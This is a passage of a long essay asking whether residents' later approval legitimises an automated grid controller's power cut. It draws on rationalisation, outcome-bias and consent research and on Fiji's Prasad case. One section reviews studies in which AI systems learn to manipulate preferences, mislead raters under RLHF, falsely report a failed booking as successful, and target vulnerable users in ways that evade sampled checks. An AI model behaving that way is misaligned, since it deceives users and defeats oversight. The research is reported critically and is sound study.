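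The Swedish surveys were months apart, which gave people plenty of time to learn more. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin reduced the gap to days.

Her first study was about San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. She surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 others the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The second group was more positive about the ban. But the groups were small and all recruited through Facebook, so they may have differed to begin with. Some residents may also have found within the week that they could manage without bottled water.

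In a second study, Laurin asked 248 smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law was about to ban it, such as parks and restaurant patios. She later asked them again, 127 two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the first group's answers stayed the same, while the second group said they had smoked less in those places than they had first reported.

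A smoker who discovers that the ban is bearable has no reason to revise her estimate of how often she smoked on patios last month. The change in her estimate therefore looks more like an attempt to make the ban seem less important to her. She may instead not want to admit to something that is now illegal, or two days of smoking elsewhere may have confused her memory. The study also measured what people remembered about their habits, and only indirectly what they thought of the law.

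In the third study, 621 Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump's presidency in early December 2016, in mid-January 2017 and in the three days after his inauguration. Because the same people answered each time, Laurin could see how their opinions were changing before Trump took office. After the inauguration, they were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive as more negative. This was true even of people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration and those who said they had learned nothing new about him.

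This is the best evidence of the three against the learning explanation, and Laurin had preregistered her analysis. But it relies on people knowing whether they had learned anything, and people in Stockholm were bad at reporting how their opinions had changed. "Nearly twice as likely" also describes the direction of the changes, not their size. If 30 people in a hundred moved up one point on a seven-point scale, 16 moved down one point and the rest didn't move, the average would rise by only 0.14 points.

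Research on cognitive dissonance, the theory that people change their attitudes to fit what they have already done, is a further reason for caution. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses a failed attempt to repeat a classic dissonance experiment and concludes that there are serious doubts about the method behind it. Laurin used different methods, so this doesn't refute her findings, but it would be unwise to assume from three field studies that people rationalise everything.

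Laurin thinks people rationalise what they feel stuck with. Her theory doesn't predict that the English students who protested against their calculated exam grades would do so, because they could still hope for a different result. Residents of the grid city can't undo last summer's power cut, so if she is right, they are more likely to rationalise the cut than to rationalise keeping the controller, which is still undecided.

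### Separating learning from rationalisation

Surveys before and after a change can show that opinion moved, but not why. Surveying the same people both times helps, because it rules out a difference in who answered. Asking them what they believe about the change's effects, as in Stockholm, helps more. The most reliable way to find out why opinion moved is to decide at random what each person is told.

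*COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling*, a survey experiment with Americans, reports that people who read a text designed to make a vaccine pass seem like the status quo thought the pass more important and less unfair than a control group did. The groups differed only in what they read, so experience of living with a pass can't explain the difference. The difference may still have a reasonable explanation, since someone might assume that an expert has already checked an established rule.

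Experiments can also test the learning explanation. If people came to approve of policies mainly because they learned that the policies worked, telling them so should raise approval a lot. *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption*, on policies about alcohol, tobacco and food, reports that such evidence raised approval by only three to five percentage points. Most participants still didn't believe the policy would work after reading that it would. Yet belief that a policy works was the best predictor of support, possibly because people first decide whether they like a policy and then conclude that it works. So if most yes voters in the grid city say they approved because the controller saved lives, we don't know whether that belief came before or after their approval.

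### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Someone with no need to make peace with a decision may still judge it differently after seeing the result. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students read about medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The patient survives in one version and dies in the other. Students rated the decision more favourably when it turned out well, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

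The first of the five studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 and again found that the outcome affected people's ratings. Similarly, patients and relatives in the air ambulance trial approved of the enrolment more often once they heard that plasma had saved lives.

In everyday life, it's often sensible to judge a decision partly by its outcome. If a surgeon's patients keep dying, she may be careless or may have missed something. Baron and Hershey's design ruled out this reason for judging by outcome, since their students already knew everything relevant. Voters in the grid city, however, don't know how good the controller's information was, so the grid staying up is some evidence in the controller's favour.

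A grid that stays up is weak evidence of a good controller, though. Suppose a good controller keeps the grid running in 95% of heatwaves and a poor one in 80%. A resident who thought the two equally likely before the heatwave should be about 54% confident that her city has a good one after the grid stays up. If she becomes convinced, she is giving the result far too much weight.

Knowing an outcome also makes it seem more predictable. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a further experiment, knowing the result still influenced people when Fischhoff asked them to answer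 as though they didn't know it, which suggests that the difference didn't come only from what the result taught them about the two armies.

Hindsight could make residents either harsher or kinder towards the controller. Because the grid survived, they may now think that a collapse was unlikely and the cut unnecessary. They may also think that anyone could have foreseen the twelve deaths. But residents who accept the controller's estimate may feel that a collapse was certain without the cut, when it may only have been possible. So a vote held later won't necessarily exaggerate support.

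### Rewarding the rescue and not the preparation

Voters may also notice some decisions and overlook others. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with records of natural disasters and government spending. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. It also estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

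Voters needn't be irrational to behave like this. A family knows when it receives a relief cheque, but may never find out that a new drain kept its house dry. Relief also goes to people who need it straight away, and a competent response is a fair reason to re-elect someone. The study can't separate these reasons from short-sightedness, because it relies on records of government spending and votes, and nobody assigned the spending at random.

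Both explanations create much the same incentives. If the grid city had bought enough backup power five years earlier to get through the heatwave without cutting anyone off, there would have been no shortage or vote, and probably no gratitude. A controller that cuts power to three districts and appears to save 188 lives is much easier to praise. A city that judges its electricity policy by votes held after emergencies may therefore spend too little on preventing them.

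### How people rate automated decisions

Most of this research is about decisions made by people. *Exploring the Roles of Trust and Social Group Preference* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2022) compared human and automated decisions about who should get COVID-19 vaccines first. Each of 1,602 Germans saw one of four versions, in which either people or an algorithm gave priority to either teachers or prisoners. Respondents thought the decision more legitimate if they wanted that group to have the vaccine, and this effect was about as strong when the algorithm decided as when people did. Respondents with more general trust in automated systems also thought the algorithm's decision more legitimate.

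"Legitimacy" here means what respondents thought of the decision, which Simmons would call an attitude. The result still matters for the grid vote, because replacing the controller with a dispatcher might have done little to narrow the gap between the districts that kept power and those that lost it.

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, described decisions by companies' algorithms, varying the details. People considered decisions with good outcomes more legitimate than those with bad ones, so they don't seem to judge machines by results any less than they do doctors. When the outcome was bad, a chance to appeal made the decision seem more legitimate. Merely telling people that an algorithm was in use didn't generally help.

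Both studies were done before most people had used a chatbot, so people may trust automated systems more or less today. The influence of outcomes and of who benefits is less likely to have disappeared, because it also appears in studies of human decisions.

Participants in both experiments read about imaginary decisions, so the results don't show whether people rationalise a real automated decision after living with it for a year. People might accept a machine's decision more readily than an official's because it seems impersonal, or less readily because there is nobody to trust. Finding out would require surveying people before and after a real automated decision. Without such evidence, applying the Stockholm and Laurin findings to the grid case means guessing that people get used to a controller's decisions much as they get used to a politician's.

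### What the 68% is evidence of

The vote shows reasonably well how residents feel now, so the city can expect less opposition than if only 30% had approved, at least outside the three districts. It is much weaker evidence that the cut was right, because voters knew the outcome and may have given it too much weight. It is also poor evidence that they would have agreed beforehand. In Stockholm, two-thirds of those with an opinion were against the charge just before the trial, and about two-thirds were in favour a few years later.

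Residents of the three districts that lost power may have become more favourable after the decision, even though their approval, at 40%, is still lower than everyone else's. Support in Stockholm also rose sharply among the drivers who paid most. The districts' approval may therefore not be a more demanding test of the decision, even though these residents were the ones who lost power.

Approval that comes from rationalisation can still waive a claim to compensation. If a woman has come to terms with losing the food in her freezer and tells the city to keep its money, her waiver can be valid even if she would have been furious the day before the power cut. People often forgive or let things go because time has passed. Her waiver is in doubt only if someone pressured her or misled her about something important, such as the 200 deaths.

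If doing something tends to make people accept it, that causes more trouble for Chwang's view that a justified expectation of later consent can make an act permissible. An official could then reasonably expect people to consent afterwards to many things they would have refused beforehand. Chwang excludes consent that comes from brainwashing, but the drivers in Stockholm changed their minds without being brainwashed. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose unpopular policies because voters will like them afterwards. Officials who rely on such a prediction should at least have some reason to think that people will approve because of what they learn, and not just because they have got used to the decision.

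A survey taken before the heatwave would help to tell these apart. Suppose that in spring the city had asked a random sample whether a controller should be allowed to cut off three districts to prevent a likely collapse, and 45% had said yes. We would then know that approval was 23 points higher after the cut, but not why. Suppose also that researchers went to a similar city with no such cut and randomly gave residents different amounts of information. These invented results show how the comparison would work:

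| Who answered | What they knew | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Similar city, first group | The general plan only | 45% |
| Similar city, second group | Also the risks and options on the day of the cut | 52% |
| Similar city, third group | Also how the cut turned out | 58% |
| Grid city's voters | All of this, after living with the cut for a year | 68% |

The first seven points come from facts directly relevant to whether the cut was a good decision. The next six come from knowing the outcome, and are partly a reasonable response to it and partly outcome bias. The last ten might come from rationalisation, but residents who spent six hours without power may also have learned things that nobody could learn from reading about it. The two cities may also differ in other ways.

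The researchers could carry out the experiment in the other city after the heatwave, but the spring survey has to happen before the power goes off, because afterwards nobody in the grid city could answer it without knowing what happened. The survey should therefore be a condition of installing the controller, and it should use the same wording as any later vote the city holds.

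## What changes when the system that decided is still running?

A survey taken before the heatwave would show how far opinion had moved by the time of the vote. But the controller ran the grid throughout that year, which can make the vote less reliable in four ways. The controller produces much of the evidence that voters rely on. The city has come to depend on the controller. The ballot may combine last summer's cut and next summer's service in a single question. And the controller, or something connected to it, may change what residents think.

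All four problems would be smaller if the city had switched the controller off the day after the cut. Residents could then have judged it as they judge a mayor who has left office.

### Evidence, dependence and a double question

Independent engineers can check the controller's estimate for one afternoon, but a year of its records is harder to check. Suppose that after the heatwave the controller makes forty smaller cuts and records that each one prevented a failure. Residents hear that it prevented forty failures, but nobody knows how a dispatcher would have handled those afternoons, because the controller handled all of them. If dispatchers had run the grid on alternate weeks, the city could compare their results with the controller's.

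The city can grow more dependent on the controller over the same year. The day after the cut, the city could perhaps have gone back to human dispatchers within a week. A year later, half the dispatchers have found other jobs, and training replacements would take two years. A resident who thinks the controller chose the wrong districts may now vote yes because she fears two summers of blackouts. Avoiding blackouts is a good reason to keep the controller, but it has no bearing on whether the cut was right. Like Hume's man on the ship, she has no good way to leave, and the controller's year of operation has made leaving harder.

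A single question about both a past decision and the system's future can hide what people think about each. Suppose 46% of residents think the cut was right and want to keep the controller, 22% think the cut was wrong but still want to keep it, and 32% reject both. Residents vote on whether they approve of the controller's decision, and everyone expects the city to scrap the controller if the answer is no. If the 22% care more about the next heatwave than the last one, they vote yes. The city then announces that 68% of residents approve of the cut, even though 54% think it was wrong.

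Asking two separate questions would fix most of this with little extra effort. Some residents might still say the cut was right because they need the controller and want to keep it, so the city should also promise that their answers about the cut won't affect whether the controller stays.

### Acceptance that power produces

Better ballot questions can't help if the controller has already changed what people think. *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, by the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), explains why agreement produced this way may be worthless. Williams thought the first task of politics was to secure order, safety and the conditions for cooperation. A state that does this by terrorising some of its subjects has become part of the problem it was meant to solve. So a state that claims authority over people owes each of them a justification, and its power alone doesn't provide one.

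Williams points out that people can be "drilled by coercive power itself into accepting its exercise", so their acceptance of what the state tells them doesn't by itself show that the state has justified its power. He therefore endorses what he calls the critical theory principle, which says that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if they accept it only because the power it is meant to justify has made them accept it.

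Without a principle like this, a ruler could become more legitimate by using more of the power that needed justifying. Simmons had this worry about indoctrination. Unlike Simmons, Williams gives acceptance some weight, but only after asking where it came from.

He thought that hierarchies based on race or gender were an easy case. It is easy to explain why the people at the top believe in them, and if the people at the bottom believe in them too, the hierarchy itself probably caused that belief. He admitted that in other cases it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power.

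The article *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* argues that this principle fits badly with the rest of Williams's theory, because Williams wanted to derive political standards from political life itself, whereas the principle is a standard for beliefs. That may be a problem for Williams, but it makes the principle easier to apply to the grid case. The controller isn't a state and doesn't drill anyone. But if the principle is about bad ways of coming to believe that a power is justified, it can apply to a machine that cuts off people's electricity as well as to a king.

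### When influence is partial or unintended

Taken literally, the principle would rule out approval of almost anything that works. For example, people approve of the controller because it helped to provide a year of reliable electricity. That is a good reason, since they have seen evidence that the controller does its job.

Residents' approval is suspect if whatever produced it would have worked equally well for a bad controller. Suppose a city app notifies residents of every failure the controller prevents but never of its mistakes. The app would make a poor controller look almost as good as an excellent one. The brainwashing that Chwang excludes interferes with people's reasoning, whereas the app gives them misleading facts, but approval produced either way is equally weak evidence about the controller's quality.

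Influence can make residents' approval worth less even when nobody intended to mislead them. Residents who have heard only about the successes know equally little whether a manager hid the mistakes or a programmer forgot to include them. Intent still matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame.

Influence is also usually partial. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes Williams's test of whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they hadn't been subject to force. For the grid, we can ask whether a resident would still have voted yes if she had learned the relevant facts without the controller's influence. A committed supporter who used the app every day might have voted yes anyway. But the test is hard to apply to any particular person, who may not know the answer herself.

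Williams thought that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that dividing states into legitimate and illegitimate ones was artificial and useful only for certain purposes. This suggests that slightly influenced approval should count slightly less, rather than not at all. But a vote needs a dividing line, because one side either has a majority or doesn't.

### How many minds would influence have to change?

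Suppose that influence turned a share *c* of would-be opponents into yes voters and had no other effect. Let *a* be informed approval, the share of residents who would have voted yes without the influence. The yes vote then consists of these people and the converts:

0.68 = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

Rearranging this gives:

*a* = (0.68 − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

The table shows the results if all one million residents voted.

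| Share of would-be opponents converted (*c*) | Informed approval | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 64% | 36,000 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 80,000 |
| 0.36 | 50% | 180,000 |
| 0.48 | 38% | 295,000 |

The majority disappears only if *c* is above 0.36, meaning influence changed the votes of more than a third of the people who would otherwise have voted no. A defender of the controller can fairly say that weak influence wouldn't have changed the result.

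In the three districts that lost power, only 40% of residents voted yes. If *c* was 0.36 everywhere, informed approval was only 6% in these districts, compared with 69% in the other seven. The value of *c* can't have been above 0.40 in these three districts, because influence can't have produced more yes votes than were cast.

The city can't work out *c* from the vote alone. It would need a comparison group, such as people in a similar city who learned the same facts but had no controller. If 58% of that group approved, and influence explained the whole difference, *c* would be about 0.24.

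This very simple model assumes that influence never backfires. If *c* was 0.36 but the app also annoyed a tenth of would-be supporters into voting no, informed approval would have been 59%, not 50%. It also ignores turnout. If residents were evenly split, and every supporter voted but only 47% of opponents did, approval would be 68% without anyone changing their mind.

The formula also treats every change of mind as suspect, although someone persuaded by true and relevant information should count as an informed supporter. And removing the influence doesn't make the remaining voters well informed. If the figure of 200 deaths is wrong, it may have misled people who would have voted yes without any persuasion. The formula counts them as informed, so the city also needs the engineers' check.

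### Past, present and future preferences

The city may not be able to avoid the problem by choosing more carefully when to ask. It could go by what residents wanted before it installed the controller, what they wanted at the time of each decision, or what they think looking back. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines these options for AI systems in general and finds that each can go badly wrong.

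They started from a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making a series of choices. At each step the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and the system receives a numerical reward. It looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Normally a single fixed reward function represents what a person wants, so in the model her preferences never change.

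Carroll and colleagues added a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The person can therefore give an action a high score now and a low one once she has changed, so somebody has to decide which score to use.

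In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each further one +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, its total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases. If the changed person would give higher average scores than the system could get by leaving her as she was, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change her.

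Using Bob's initial preferences seems to solve this because the system then leaves him alone, but it can cause what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system started, it would keep him one and try to win him back if he changed his mind. Asking him again from time to time may not help, since he would probably say he wanted things to stay the same. Initial preferences can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that goes by his original ambition would keep encouraging him.

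The remaining option is to let people judge at the end, as the grid city does. People often understand their own wants better in retrospect. But the system then has no incentive to respect what they wanted earlier, which Carroll and colleagues say gives it "carte blanche" to influence them. The system would convert Bob even if it planned only one step ahead, because only the converted Bob gives a score. In a less extreme example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

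No date for consulting people's preferences works in every case, because preferences can change for good reasons, such as learning more, or for bad ones, such as the system's influence. In the grid case, a survey before the installation would be free of the controller's influence, but it would hold residents to opinions they formed before anyone knew how well the controller worked. The vote a year later can take that experience into account, but the controller may have influenced how residents vote.

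Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards. One uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, but this also excludes anything useful the system might have taught them. Another treats one set of preferences as correct, so someone has to choose that set. A third considers only the next step, but a website that maximises the next click still has an incentive to show clickbait. The most cautious standard allows a policy only if every version of the person, including those she might become, finds it at least as good as having the system do nothing, and often doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

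Several of these standards depend on knowing what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This is hard to say for a power grid, because "nothing" might mean control by a dispatcher, control by simple relays, or a blackout, and residents' opinions would have developed differently under each. Carroll and colleagues recommend extra caution when this baseline is hard to define.

Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that these failures are possible but not how common they are. They also point out that people usually help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences matter. The grid city may be able to do the same. If 60% of residents had approved of such a cut before the heatwave and 68% did a year later, it would hardly matter which majority counted. If the two majorities disagreed, the city would have to find out why people had changed their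 minds.

### Training on approval

Bob's system calculates the best policy. A real system can end up influencing people without planning anything, because its developers have trained it on people's approval. Developers often train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the kinds of answer that do well.

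*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that an imperfect reward taught a model to persuade the people evaluating it even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded a model only for being correct, its answers became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On factual questions, this was because the model gave right answers with unconvincing explanations. So a system's quality and people's approval of it can change separately.

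In another experiment, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model to get positive ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, a user wanted to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user could read the model's replies but couldn't see that the booking had failed, and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned an error. During training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to discourage the user from going, for example by asking whether he really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

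In a setting where users talked about personal problems, only a few rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. It behaved well with everyone else, so a check on a small sample of conversations could easily have missed the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed nothing unusual either. Adding safety training helped little. Filtering out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

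These results come from a small model and simulated users, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of their settings are unrealistic, so the results don't show how often commercial systems mislead people. But the researchers never told the model to lie, and the booking example is uncomfortably close to the grid case. Residents can't see what would have happened without the cut, just as the user can't see that the booking failed. In both cases, the system's own account is the easiest one to believe.

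### How far a conversation can move people

A system that talks to people can change their opinions more directly. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 participants. Reading a language model's messages changed people's views even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

AI models can change people's political opinions more through conversation than through a written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. In two comparisons, a conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after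 people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested. But the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, had researched the issues and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can provide. When the researchers limited the models to human typing speed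 and message length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders made more false ones.

The most relevant result for the grid vote is that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. The 48% figure seems well above the 36% needed to overturn the grid city's majority.

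However, everyone in the experiment had the conversation, and they answered as soon as it ended. Some opponents might also have answered differently the second time without any persuasion. Even if we ignore this, *c* would reach 0.36 only if three-quarters of would-be opponents in the grid city had such a conversation just before voting. That is 375,000 people, and the conversations in the experiment typically took 14 minutes. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas residents might close the app after one question.

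The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If conversions faded at the same rate, one conversation with every would-be opponent months before the vote would make *c* about 0.07, and informed approval would still be 66%. This is a rough estimate, because the number of people who switch sides needn't fall at the same rate as the average effect. Residents might also use an app every week for a year, and these experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

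Telling people that a message is AI-written may not protect them from being persuaded by it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved people's views on policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and labelling them made no significant difference. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. So telling residents that the app belongs to the company that sells the controller might help more than telling them it is an AI system. This is a guess, since people may react differently to a commercial interest than to a political one.

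### Controllers that can't talk and apps that can

We can learn very little from the persuasion experiments about a controller that only operates switches and keeps a log, because it can't argue with anyone. However, the manager may quote its log when she argues with someone.

The controller could still affect the vote through the power cuts themselves. Suppose the engineers adjust it every month to reduce complaints. A cut to a wealthy district brings 500 complaints, while the same cut to a poor district brings 50, because people there have less time to complain or don't expect an answer. The adjustments will gradually move the cuts to the poor district. Complaints will fall, and most of the city will be happier with the controller, although the cuts will be no safer. The engineers will have trained the controller on approval, even though it never talks to anyone. The city can prevent this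 by not using complaints as the target.

Suppose the controller's manufacturer also provides an app where residents can ask why their power went off. The app might be very useful, for example to a woman who needs to know whether her mother's oxygen machine will keep working tonight. But if the manufacturer trains the app on users' ratings, it may learn to give whichever explanation calms people down. Bernard Williams's principle then applies more directly, because the company whose controller is on the ballot is also shaping what voters think of it.

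Residents might instead ask an unrelated company's chatbot about the vote. It could change as many minds, and its errors would matter as much, but it has no power over anyone's electricity. The principle therefore gives no reason to discount the votes it changes, any more than those a newspaper changes. This difference disappears if one company supplies both the chatbot and the controller. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models argue for.

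The city could measure the app's influence by giving it to only half of all households, chosen by lot, until the vote is over. Suppose a survey just before the vote finds 70% approval among people with the app and 66% among those without it. If the two groups haven't influenced each other, the app has won over about 12% of the people who had it and would otherwise have been opponents. The survey wouldn't show whether true information or misleading answers changed their minds, so someone independent would also have to read a sample of what the app told them.

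## Can continuing consent make up for consent that was never given?

Suppose the city finds that what the app told people changed very few votes. Two-thirds of residents still want the controller to keep running the grid. The controller is still in use, so their agreement doesn't come too late, unlike agreement to last summer's cut. If they can also end the controller's use by withdrawing their agreement, it is continuing consent, which might seem to repair the whole arrangement, including the way it began.

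A smaller case shows why continuing consent can seem to make up for consent that was never given. While you are in hospital for a month, your brother lets his friend Marta move into your spare room, though he has no right to. When you come home, you can tell her to leave whenever you like, but you get on well and she stays for a year.

By then Marta is clearly living there with your consent. A twelve-month lease signed on the day she arrived would have been weaker consent in one respect, because you would have agreed only once, before you knew what she was like. You knew her habits and could have ended the arrangement in any week, so her staying is good evidence of what you wanted.

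Hume thought that almost all governments began in usurpation. If nothing could make up for a bad beginning, hardly any government would have the right to rule today, however freely its citizens supported it. Simmons might accept that conclusion, but most people would rather say that a government can gain a right it lacked at first. Its citizens' free and continuing agreement may well be how it does so.

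### What a year of agreement leaves out

Although you agreed to Marta living in your flat, you never agreed to her moving in. If she broke a lamp in the first month, she still owes you for it, and your brother still owes you an apology. You can let them both off, but letting her stay isn't enough to do that.

Similarly, a vote to keep the controller concerns its use next summer. The families of the twelve people who died have claims from last summer, and their neighbours' satisfaction with the controller since then doesn't resolve those claims. Continuing consent can give the city permission to use the controller from the day people give it, but not for the months before.

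The flat also differs from the grid in that you could ask Marta to leave without anyone else's agreement, but no resident can free her own home from the controller without leaving the grid. Only a majority can withdraw consent. If 68% vote to keep the controller, the other 320,000 people haven't given continuing consent.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different standard that may suit those people better. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that you are unfree if someone else can interfere in your life as he pleases, even if he is kind. A worker who signs a contract letting her employer treat her however he likes has consented, but he still dominates her. So Pettit doesn't think consent is enough to make power acceptable, or that public decisions need to originate in it. He cares more about whether people can effectively contest decisions that go against their interests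 or ideas. For that, officials have to give reasons that people can challenge, and someone impartial has to hear the challenge and be able to change the decision.

In later work Pettit suggests that when a decision goes against you, you should be able to see it as bad luck, not as the result of someone else's power over you. A woman whose district loses electricity first can see it that way if the district was picked by a fair lottery, but not if the controller chose it because people there seldom complain.

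A lone resident can contest a decision even if 680,000 people disagree with her. But nobody can contest a power cut in the few seconds before it happens, so she has to challenge the rule beforehand or the result afterwards. The right to contest can also be unavailable in practice, as many Israelis found when they tried to phone the Health Ministry about their quarantine orders. And Simmons could object that a firm can't sign you up without asking, however well it handles complaints, though that objection is weaker for a grid that everyone shares. Pettit's standard gives the 320,000 who lost the vote a way to contest the decision, so the city has reason to offer both a vote and a right to contest.

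### Acceptance and submission in Fiji

Courts have had to decide when public acceptance makes an unlawful government lawful. In a 1981 case from the Seychelles, a taxpayer argued that he owed nothing under decrees issued by a government that had seized power. The court upheld the decrees. One judge held that if a coup government has lasted long enough and has the people's consent, it becomes legitimate from its first day, and that nobody can divide its rule into legitimate and illegitimate periods.

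This makes sense as a rule about tax, even though it seems to contradict the example of Marta. People need to know which decrees are valid, so the court backdated the decrees' legal effect, much as agency law does when a landlord ratifies a repair. The judge's reasoning doesn't show that anyone had agreed to the coup on the day it happened. A court could recognise the tax decrees and still compensate a man whom soldiers had beaten that morning.

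The Seychelles court's president also said that courts had recognised obedience as a form of ratification. That is more worrying, since people may obey soldiers out of fear. In *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001), the Court of Appeal of Fiji discussed the Seychelles case and set a stricter standard.

In May 2000 an armed group took Fiji's government hostage in parliament. Ten days later the head of the armed forces took power and declared that he was abolishing the 1997 constitution. In July he handed power to an unelected civilian government. Chandrika Prasad, a farmer who had to leave his home after the coup, asked the courts to declare that the constitution was still in force. He won, and the new government appealed. The table lists the main tests the Court of Appeal applied.

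| Test | What the court found |
|---|---|
| The government must prove, to a high standard, that it has firm control and the people's agreement | It had control, but its evidence came almost entirely from officials |
| It must have no rival, including a peaceful one | The elected government was ready to return |
| People must be following its orders | They were, but this proved little because routine administration had hardly changed |
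| They must do so from acceptance and support, not fear of force | The government hadn't shown this, and emergency rules restricted protest |
| A longer time in power makes acceptance more likely | It had governed for about seven months |
| Elections are powerful evidence of acceptance | It hadn't held any |

The court applied these tests to the situation on the day of the hearing, so a government that failed them once might pass later. It refused to rely on the commander's statement that most people accepted the new government. Prasad's lawyers had filed five volumes of evidence to the contrary from trade unions, religious groups and others. One witness said the authorities had withdrawn permission for a peace rally less than 48 hours before it was due to start. The court held that the constitution was still in force, and that people's "passive compliance" was hardly persuasive evidence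 that they accepted its abolition.

The judges also said that in an emergency the commander could have taken whatever steps were necessary to free the hostages and restore order, even steps the constitution didn't provide for. But that permission was temporary and didn't allow him to replace the constitution. Similarly, a heatwave might justify letting the controller cut power that afternoon without justifying the controller's use for the following year.

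The court rejected the government's claim to be lawful, but accepted that ordinary acts needed to run the country could stand if they didn't impair people's constitutional rights or directly help the takeover. If a city should never have installed its controller, it could likewise treat a year of electricity bills and repair contracts as valid without approving the cut.

Dziedzic (2019) points out in *Landmark and Limitations* that the interim government largely accepted the ruling, which is remarkable. *A Victory for Democracy* is more critical and argues that the court left it possible for the military's administration to stay in office. The tests also work only if the people in power obey them. In 2009 the same court ruled against a government installed after a later coup, and the next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed the judges.

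The first test is the most useful for the grid vote because it requires the city to show that people accept the controller. Residents who pay their bills and keep their lights on are like the Fijians who kept dealing with the tax office. To claim their agreement, the city has to give them a safe and realistic chance to refuse.

### Jefferson's expiry date

People may also keep an arrangement because ending it is too difficult. To get round this, Jefferson proposed in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789) that laws expire, because the earth belongs to the living and one generation can't bind the next. The Constitutional Law Foundation's *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* explains that he used mortality tables to calculate that most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead in about nineteen years. He thought anyone who enforced the law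 after that was relying on force.

Jefferson argued that the people's power to repeal a law they dislike isn't equivalent to an expiry date. The people can't easily assemble, factions take over public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A law may therefore survive even though most people would like it repealed. If it expires instead, its supporters have to get it passed again.

Madison was sceptical. In his reply, which the University of Chicago Press reproduces, he considered constitutions, laws that make lasting commitments, and ordinary laws separately. He argued that a constitution that expired might leave a country without a government. Lasting commitments include debts, and he thought it fair for later generations to share the cost of debts that pay for things that benefit them. If ordinary laws expired, he argued, property that depended on them would lose value as the expiry date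 approached.

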